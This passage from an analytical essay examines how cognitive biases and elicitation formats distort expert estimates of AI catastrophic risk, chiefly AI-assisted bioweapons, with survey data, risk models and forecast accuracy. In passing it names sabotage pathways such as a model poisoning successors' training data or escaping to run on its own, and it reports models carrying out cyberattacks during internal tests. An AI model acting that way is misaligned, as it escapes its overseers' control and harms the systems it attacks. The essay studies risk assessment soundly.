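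Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. Among those who read a list of five possible diagnoses, 32% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read only the most harmless diagnosis.

Anthropic's sabotage assessment is organized much like a fault tree, with eight named pathways, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or escaping to run on its own, and a section for other pathways. If assessors behave like the mechanics, they will give too little weight to that last section and underestimate the total risk. For biological weapons, where researchers have described many routes in detail, assessors could well overestimate it.

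### How many boxes are on the form

The choice of answer options can distort probabilities even when everyone understands what each option covers. Fox and Clemen (2005) call this partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every option equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

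A simple way to express this is

judged probability = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*)*p*,

where *p* is what the person would say without the bias, *n* is the number of options and *λ* is the pull toward equal shares. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1%, and *λ* is only 0.1. On a yes-or-no form, the answer becomes 5.9%. On a form with one box for no attack and four boxes for attacks of different sizes, the four attack boxes add up to 8.9%. Even a weak pull matters when the true probability is small, and it almost always pushes estimates of rare disasters up.

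The doctors in the abdominal pain study gave gastroenteritis 31% when it was one of three options and 16% when it was one of six, very close to equal shares of 33% and 17%. But their estimates for ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19% to 15%, so equal shares can't be the whole explanation. The bias took another form in the project behind *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), where cancer specialists had to mark several probabilities on a single line and seemed to choose the spacing for how it looked.

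### Probabilities below one percent

Very small probabilities pose an additional problem because people have little experience with them and few ways to check their answers. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson ran five experiments in which people converted proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. Participants made systematic errors even though the task involved no uncertainty about the facts.

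The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, found that the answer format greatly changed the public's estimates of the risk of human extinction. A sample of 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that humanity would die out by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and their median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

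Besides changing the answer format, the follow-up gave ten examples, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. Those examples could have served as anchors, so comparing the surveys doesn't isolate the effect of writing "1 in X". The comparison also doesn't show which answer is more accurate. People who answer in percentages may stick to whole numbers from 1 to 99, and the true probability might be well below 1%.

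*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", which suggests another explanation. Someone who wants to express a faint worry might choose a much smaller probability when writing it as "1 in X".

Response format should affect specialists who have thought about a risk for years much less than it affects the public, but even modest errors matter in the estimates behind safety thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test. If the response format shifted experts' answers by a factor of five, it would change the estimate as much as that AI capability did. If the format shifted both percentages by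 the same factor, the fivefold ratio between them would be more reliable than either percentage.

Merely asking experts about a rare event may also inflate the probability they give it. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* says that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them once someone asks. If so, experts in a risk survey will tend to guess too high, while engineers who are never asked may ignore the risk.

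Some people also write "50%" when they mean they have no idea. If nine experts estimate 0.1% and a tenth writes 50%, their average is about 5%, although the median is still 0.1%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, found that people answer 0%, 50% or 100% less often when they use a visual scale than when they write in a percentage.

Doctors in the cancer project had trouble with several of the formats used to elicit probabilities. One was to imagine 100 patients with a particular set of characteristics, which was supposed to make the probabilities concrete, but the disease was so rare in the Netherlands that the doctors could hardly do it. Experts would presumably find it even harder to imagine 100 bioterrorist groups.

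AI researchers' answers depend on the form of the question too. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others asked for the probability of the event by a given year. Both are ways of asking for the same forecast, but the answers differed on every prediction question. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared similar formats and found that people answered more reliably when they gave a quantity for a fixed probability.

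### What "very low" means

Companies often use words instead of small numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also does this, but it publishes definitions of its terms. "Very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means up to 1%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and put numbers on these terms. The readers' numbers differed significantly from the official ones, even when they had the definitions available.

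In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues repeated the work with the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term. Mandel and Irwin (2023) similarly found, in an experiment with 1,202 people, that participants agreed better with a standard scale when they saw numbers, with or without words, than words alone.

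Professionals also interpret such terms differently. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a survey in which 23 intelligence officers attached different numbers to the same common expressions, and a study in which German accountants took the terms in international accounting standards to mean lower probabilities than American accountants did. How bad an outcome is also affects how people read the words, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) discuss, so the words are awkward to use on a scale for catastrophes.

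In its February summary, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research "very low", the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. The summary table gives no numbers for these labels, and the text below it describes all four risks as "low". If the company means 0.01% by "very low" and a reader takes it to mean 5%, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 500. Budescu's results suggest that outsiders will tend to read the label as a higher probability than the company intends. Two assessors at the company could also agree on "very low" without discovering that one means 0.01% and the other 2%.

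The labels also make changes in risk hard to follow. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Suppose the estimate had risen from 0.1% to 0.3% in April and then to 0.4% in August. The label would have changed only after the smaller increase.

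According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. These incidents were behind the August change, and because they were memorable, availability bias could have made assessors overreact. But attacks on real systems during tests are also good evidence about how models behave, so raising the rating seems right. Without numbers, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic raised it by the right amount.

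Outsiders can still dispute whether the evidence supports a label. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of the risk from automated research as "very low".

### When experts confer

Group discussion can help experts catch each other's mistakes, but it can also spread one expert's mistake to the rest. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making*, gave puzzles to US bomber crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews were more likely to adopt a correct answer from the pilot, the senior member, than from the gunner. Similar deference on a safety panel would pull the decision about whether to act toward the most senior person's view. Whether the decision is then too strict or too lax depends on that person and the financial and institutional pressures on them.

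Groups also spend too much time on what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the strongest candidate. Fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided up the information so that no member alone could see that candidate's full strengths, although each group still had every fact between them. A panel on biological risk might include a virologist, a terrorism analyst and an AI tester, each of whom knows something important that the others don't. If they mostly discuss the published test scores, they could overestimate or underestimate the real harm those scores imply.

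Shared information also makes a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of *n* experts all have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the panel is worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent experts. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.8.

People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most other students would make the same choice they had. Safety staff who assume that any sensible specialist shares their view have little reason to seek out specialists who disagree.

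Even real agreement can be a poor sign of accuracy. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students answered factual questions and could revise their answers after seeing other people's. The answers moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

Something similar might have happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the results of a laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both at once, the convergence might reflect learning from the trial, conformity or both.

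Specialists don't always conform. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave subject specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) incentives to persuade each other over four months. Neither group changed the other's views much. Experts with settled opinions and no common employer seem less susceptible to group pressure than students meeting for an hour, but they may be slower to learn from one another.

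### Does expertise protect against these biases?

Expertise helps most when people find out quickly whether they were right. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that US weather forecasters, who made forecasts every day and learned the results soon afterward, were well calibrated. The mechanics also got plenty of feedback, but it was about individual cars, and nobody had ever asked them to estimate the share of failures that a diagram left out.

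People who assess AI risk almost never learn whether their probabilities were right. In that respect they are more like the students or the reactor analysts than the weather forecasters, so their judgments are probably biased in the same directions. The biases may differ in size, because a specialist who knows the subject should be less sensitive to an arbitrary anchor or to the number of boxes on a form. No experiment has measured how much less sensitive specialists are when they make the judgments that AI companies use.

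| Bias | Likely direction | Judgment most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Ranges too narrow, and expected risk often too low | Whether the evidence is good enough to act on |
| Anchoring | Toward the first number, so too low when a new model is much better than the last | What test results imply about real harm |
| Availability | Too high for vivid, much-discussed attacks; too low for harms without precedent | How likely an attack is |
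| Unpacking | Too high for the routes on a list; too low for everything else | How likely an attack is, and where to set the threshold |
| Partition dependence | Too high for rare disasters that have their own answer boxes | How likely an attack is |
| Response format | Much higher in percentages than as "1 in X" in the public surveys | How likely an attack is, and where to set a risk threshold |
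| Verbal labels | Readers' numbers closer to 50% than the writer intended | Whether the evidence is good enough to act on |
| Deference | Toward the senior member's view | Whether the evidence is good enough to act on |
| Shared information | Toward what everyone already knows, with too much confidence | What test results imply about real harm |
| False consensus | Disagreement looks smaller than it is | Where to set the threshold, and whether to act |

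## What numbers do experts give for AI-enabled biological harm?

Several groups have asked experts for the probability of a large human-caused epidemic, with and without help from AI. Typical answers are a few tenths of a percent a year without much AI help and around 1% a year with it. Individual answers often differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The typical answers are similar across studies partly because the studies share evidence and participants.

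### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The participants then estimated this chance again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a specified ability by early 2026.

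The median expert first estimated a 0.3% chance per year of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Some other AI abilities raised it by about as much, and the generalists gave similar answers. Over ten years, 0.3% a year adds up to about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% a year to about 14%. At 100,000 or more deaths per epidemic, the increase means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

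In another scenario, AI lets half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in this scenario at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if AI companies blocked jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), developers had to keep the weights of frontier models private, and all major economies legally required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. No AI company can put them all in place by itself, so a company deciding whether its own filters are good enough shouldn't count on the full reduction.

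Experts and generalists both expected AI to reach these abilities in about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median respondent thought a model would match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Most participants therefore predicted a date at least five years too late, on a question close to the experts' own field.

This mistake changes which of the two risk figures is more useful. Suppose one expert held both median views, and let *q* be that expert's probability that AI would match the virologists by early 2026. Then

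0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*,

where *r* is the risk if AI fails to match them. Since *r* can't be negative, *q* is at most 20%. On learning that AI had already passed, this expert should have moved most of the way to 1.5%. The expert might instead decide that a test AI passed so early must be a poor sign of danger. That would be a fair response, but the expert should then say which test result would be a better sign.

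### A wider gap in 2022

Experts and generalists disagreed much more in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where neither group persuaded the other over four months. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives their final median forecasts for harm from pathogens by 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
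|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups gave nearly the same probabilities for natural catastrophes, which can be estimated partly from history. Their probabilities for extinction from an engineered pathogen, which has no historical precedent, differed by a factor of a hundred.

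Fourteen biological risk experts entered the tournament, eight of them graduate students. Only seven completed the final survey, so the median of their answers is one person's answer. Because the organizers had recruited some of the experts for their interest in existential risk, Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, compared with the superforecasters' 4%. But when asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, the median expert answered zero for both states and other groups, while the superforecasters expected 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Perhaps the experts never connected their overall estimate to particular scenarios, or had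 in mind one that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They might also have expected most of the danger after 2050. Some may have written 0 because they were asked for a number of attacks, even if 0.1 was closer to what they believed.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament forecasts into yearly risks. For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, the superforecasters' answers imply a risk of about 0.05% a year. The experts' answers imply that the yearly risk nearly doubles after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points, which puts it at around 0.2% before then.

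The 2022 experts gave an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, almost the same yearly probability as the 2025 experts gave one that kills 100,000. At least one panel was very wrong, unless most human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill 80 million. The estimates most likely conflict because the panels had different members.

### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

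A survey median comes without any working that a reader could check. Righetti's GovAI report, which Anthropic cites in its own *Risk Report*, provides the working for one kind of attack. A lone individual or a group of up to five people makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Righetti estimates yearly deaths by multiplying six quantities:

people who could afford to try × share able to make the virus × share of those who would also succeed outside a laboratory × share who try in a year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic.

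He separately estimates the number, skills and motives of people in three groups. Arrows in the table show what changes if AI crosses his proposed threshold for laboratory and planning help. The last row is the product of the rounded figures above it.

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
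| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside a laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

Expected releases total about 0.008 a year without the AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly risk rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulations, which draw each input from a range instead of using a single value, give 0.15% and 1.05%. At roughly 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, he reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values that increase at about $100 billion.

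If AI also helped attackers to find more dangerous viruses, his estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths.

Biologists account for about three-quarters of the expected releases without AI, but graduates account for 60% with it because they far outnumber biologists. This is why Righetti, like the companies, focuses so heavily on novices.

A laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the increase from 1% to 11% among graduates. That change alone raises the yearly risk to about 0.5%, which accounts for a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other groups and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. The planning help in his proposed line has no visible effect because he assumes it is roughly offset by the lower average ability of the people who now pass the laboratory stage.

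Forecasters in a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute expected a similarly weak link between laboratory results and risk. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found fivefold uplift. In Righetti's model, multiplying only the graduates' laboratory success rate by five raises the risk 1.8-fold.

The weakest input is the share of people who would try. One database lists 13 people who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A review of past cases by a colleague of Righetti's found about two who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million graduates a year. Righetti also considered the rate of known plots to assassinate US presidents, which is closer to 0.1, and settled on 0.03. Some survey respondents put the rate as high as 100 per million, but he thought they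 had probably misread the question. Even at one per million, the yearly risk would be about 1.2% without help from AI.

Righetti calls the figures of 2,000 and 14,000 expected deaths, but they are the medians of his simulations, and an expected value is a mean. Multiplying his 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, not 2,000. His 90% range without AI runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths. If the results are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, their mean is about four times their median, or 8,000. The same calculation with AI gives nearly 60,000. The increase would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, worth over $400 billion at the value he uses for a life. Most of the added deaths come from unlikely but enormous epidemics, which barely affect the median.

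### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to check his estimates. The experts received $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400, for about five hours' work. They read a draft with his reasoning and estimated a range for each input. They then saw the estimate their inputs implied and could give a different final answer. After seeing a summary of everyone's results, they could revise their answers.

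| | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk with AI | Deaths a year without AI | Deaths a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median of all reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

These numbers are close for such an uncertain subject, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers could see Righetti's estimates, and he acknowledges that this could have anchored them. The Forecasting Research Institute had recommended the superforecasters because they gave good answers in its survey. Righetti also coauthored that survey and used its results for some of his inputs, so his estimate is not independent of the survey's overall median of 0.3%. He says he didn't know that median when he made his estimate.

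The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians suggest. On several inputs, one person's 90% range lay entirely above another's. The reviewers were less certain about estimates that were further removed from anything they could count. The typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

The experts' medians look inconsistent too, since the risk tripled but deaths rose by only 40%. The experts may have thought that novices would make less deadly viruses than biologists would, as several reviewers argued. Each median can also come from a different person, so the medians together may not match any one expert's view.

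Righetti warned the reviewers that multiplying many probabilities together can give too low a result, an error sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose 1% of graduates could make a virus and 20% of all graduates could avoid getting caught. Multiplying these suggests that 0.2% could do both. But those who can make a virus are probably unusually careful and determined, so perhaps half of them would avoid getting caught, which would make the right answer 0.5%. This error lowers estimates, while unpacking tends to raise them, and nobody knows which effect was stronger among these reviewers. One of them wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

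### Eighteen catastrophes in five years

A much larger study, of 272 AI experts, produced much more alarming numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk, from false information to weapons and cyberattacks.

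If organizations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they still put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 above 5%.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

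1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Few people who follow AI would give 85% for a million deaths within five years. Most of the experts probably wouldn't either.

The overlap between domains partly explains this. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues point out. Another domain, competition between developers, is mainly a reason other things might go wrong. If the 18 domains described five separate catastrophes, the chance of at least one would be 41%. If every possible catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, it would be 21.5%.

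The definition of a catastrophe matters at least as much. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of nearly $9 trillion, about 90 times the financial threshold. A severe market crash or series of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on money because it is easier to count.

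The form of the questions probably raised the answers further. Asking about 24 risks one at a time is an extreme case of unpacking. The experts rated severity on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, so spreading probability equally would put 20% on catastrophe. If an expert believes the true chance is 5%, but the equal share gets a weight of 0.3 in their answer, they would answer 9.5%, almost double what they believe.

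The study is still useful, but it is better evidence about which risks worry experts most than about how likely any of them is, because a distortion that affects all 24 risks similarly doesn't change their order. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

The Delphi results also conflict less with the biological estimates than they first appear to. A yearly risk of 1.5% comes to about 7% over five years. The experts' figure of over 10% for weapons and cyberattacks has a higher death threshold, but it also counts financial losses and non-biological weapons.

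### Median, mean or geometric mean

Combining many answers into one number requires an averaging rule. The choice of rule makes little difference when people roughly agree. For example, Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, lists estimates of 20%, 20%, 21.5%, 25% and 40% for the probability of a very large war. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 25%, and the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of their product, is 24%.

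For AI risk, the choice of average can change the result severalfold. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. If any researcher answered exactly zero, the geometric mean of all the answers is zero.

The rule can also change how dangerous AI seems to make the world. Here are five invented experts whose median estimates match those in the 2025 survey.

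| | Yearly risk without AI help | Yearly risk with AI help | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10-fold |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 1% | 10-fold |
| Expert C | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5-fold |
| Expert D | 1% | 2% | 2-fold |
| Expert E | 10% | 10% | none |
| **Median** | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5-fold |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.31% | 1.25% | 4-fold |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.3-fold |

Among these five people, the median risk estimate is five times as high with AI as without it, while the arithmetic mean is already high without AI and rises by about a quarter with it.

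The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is correct, because a one-in-five chance that Expert E's 10% is right adds two percentage points by itself. If all five are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is better. The median limits the effect of careless extreme answers, but it does the same to serious ones, so it would not change if Expert E switched from 10% to 90%.

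Medians are least informative when experts fall into two camps. According to Righetti, respondents to the 2025 survey split this way when asked whether a virus design capable of starting an epidemic already exists. Suppose 11 people say 5% and 10 say 95%. The median is 5%, but if one person switches from 5% to 95%, the median becomes 95%.

The intervals that studies report with their results don't show this kind of disagreement. The Delphi study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the researchers measured the panel's average. It would narrow with a larger panel even if the members disagreed just as much.

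For a safety threshold, the arithmetic mean is usually the better starting point, because expected harm depends on the high answers as well as the typical ones. But it is the easiest to distort, so whoever calculates it should ask the people with the most extreme answers to explain them or, better still, publish every answer.

The Delphi study reports means and the 2025 survey reports medians, which may also explain part of the contrast between them. The Delphi panel's mean for competition between developers was 16.6%, almost the same as the AI researchers' mean for existential risk. If the panel's answers were equally skewed, its median would be about 5%, and most of its members would have put that risk below 10%.

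## How accurate were experts when the outcome became known?

Nobody can yet check experts' estimates of epidemic risk, but researchers have scored their predictions about two things that feed into those estimates. Experts overestimated how much the AI of 2025 would help people with laboratory work and programming, and they mostly underestimated how fast AI's own test scores would rise.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

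In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5 of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had AI models. Righetti was a senior author.

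Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
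| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well novices would do and expected the models to help.

The trial is strong evidence against the forecasts for people with models. If the true success rate for this group had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about 0.4%.

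The result is much weaker evidence about the ratio, because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three predicted ratios. When they later pooled data from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The virologists were the furthest off on success rates, but their medians imply the smallest ratio, which was also the closest to the actual result. They seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

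The choice of measure would also have affected whether the forecasts met a safety threshold. None of the three pairs of medians meets a 2.8-fold threshold like Anthropic's. The virologists' medians would meet a threshold of ten percentage points, similar to the laboratory half of Righetti's proposal, but the superforecasters' would not.

A ratio of medians can differ a lot from the median ratio, though. Suppose one virologist predicts that success will rise from 10% to 30%, another predicts a rise from 30% to 60%, and a third predicts that it will stay at 40%. Their medians are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 1.3, but the median of their individual ratios is 2. The real virologists may have expected more uplift than their medians imply.

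The groups were also small. The virologists' medians were 20 points above everyone else's for both halves of the trial, but neither gap was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute redrew its sample many times at random to see whether the ranking would hold. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts for both halves, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The order is therefore likely but not certain, and it comes from a single trial. If the success rate had been surprisingly high, the same forecasts would have made superforecasters the least accurate group.

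### How much the result changed risk estimates

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

That is a small change after such a large surprise. The forecasters may have ignored the evidence, or thought that novices' success in a laboratory had little to do with the risk.

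Their answers to hypothetical questions help to separate these explanations. The forecasters imagined that someone repeated the trial in 2026 and that 25% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Given this fivefold uplift, the median risk was 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A simple model fits these answers. Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3%, their share grows in proportion to their success rate, and the other 0.2 points come from laboratory accidents, trained biologists and so on. Fivefold uplift then gives

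0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%.

The same model gives 1.2% if half of the novices succeed, and the forecasters' median for that case was 1.3%. Novices also plausibly account for about a third of the risk, since in Righetti's estimates people without laboratory PhDs account for about a quarter of the expected releases when AI doesn't help. Doubling the risk for a fivefold uplift therefore looks sound.

The forecasters' actual revision is harder to defend. Their own answers implied that a fall in novice success from 25% to 5% should cut the risk by more than half. They had expected 27% and saw 5.2%, but their median risk estimate fell by only a third. The trial tested the models of 2025 and the question was about 2028, but after seeing the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they believed that, the prospect of better models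 gave them little reason for such a small revision.

By this calculation, the forecasters revised their estimates slightly too little. A quarter of them had initially put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, so they had little room to go lower. Hardly any trial could settle the forecasters' wider disagreement. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and the 15 people who predicted the trial best disagreed nearly as widely. The median among those 15 was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it.

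One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), values it partly for showing how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Forecasters seem to have anchored on the trial's result. Half of their predictions for people using AI models in a 2026 repeat lay between 6% and 7.5%, although one more success among 77 people would raise the result by 1.3 percentage points. Their record on AI progress suggests that such anchoring could be a serious mistake.

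### Predicting test scores

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
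| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the misses are closer to one error than to four independent ones.

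The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected more progress. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions whose answers were known, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

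In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. An AI company therefore can't settle a dispute about catastrophic risk by picking the panelist with the best record of predicting test scores.

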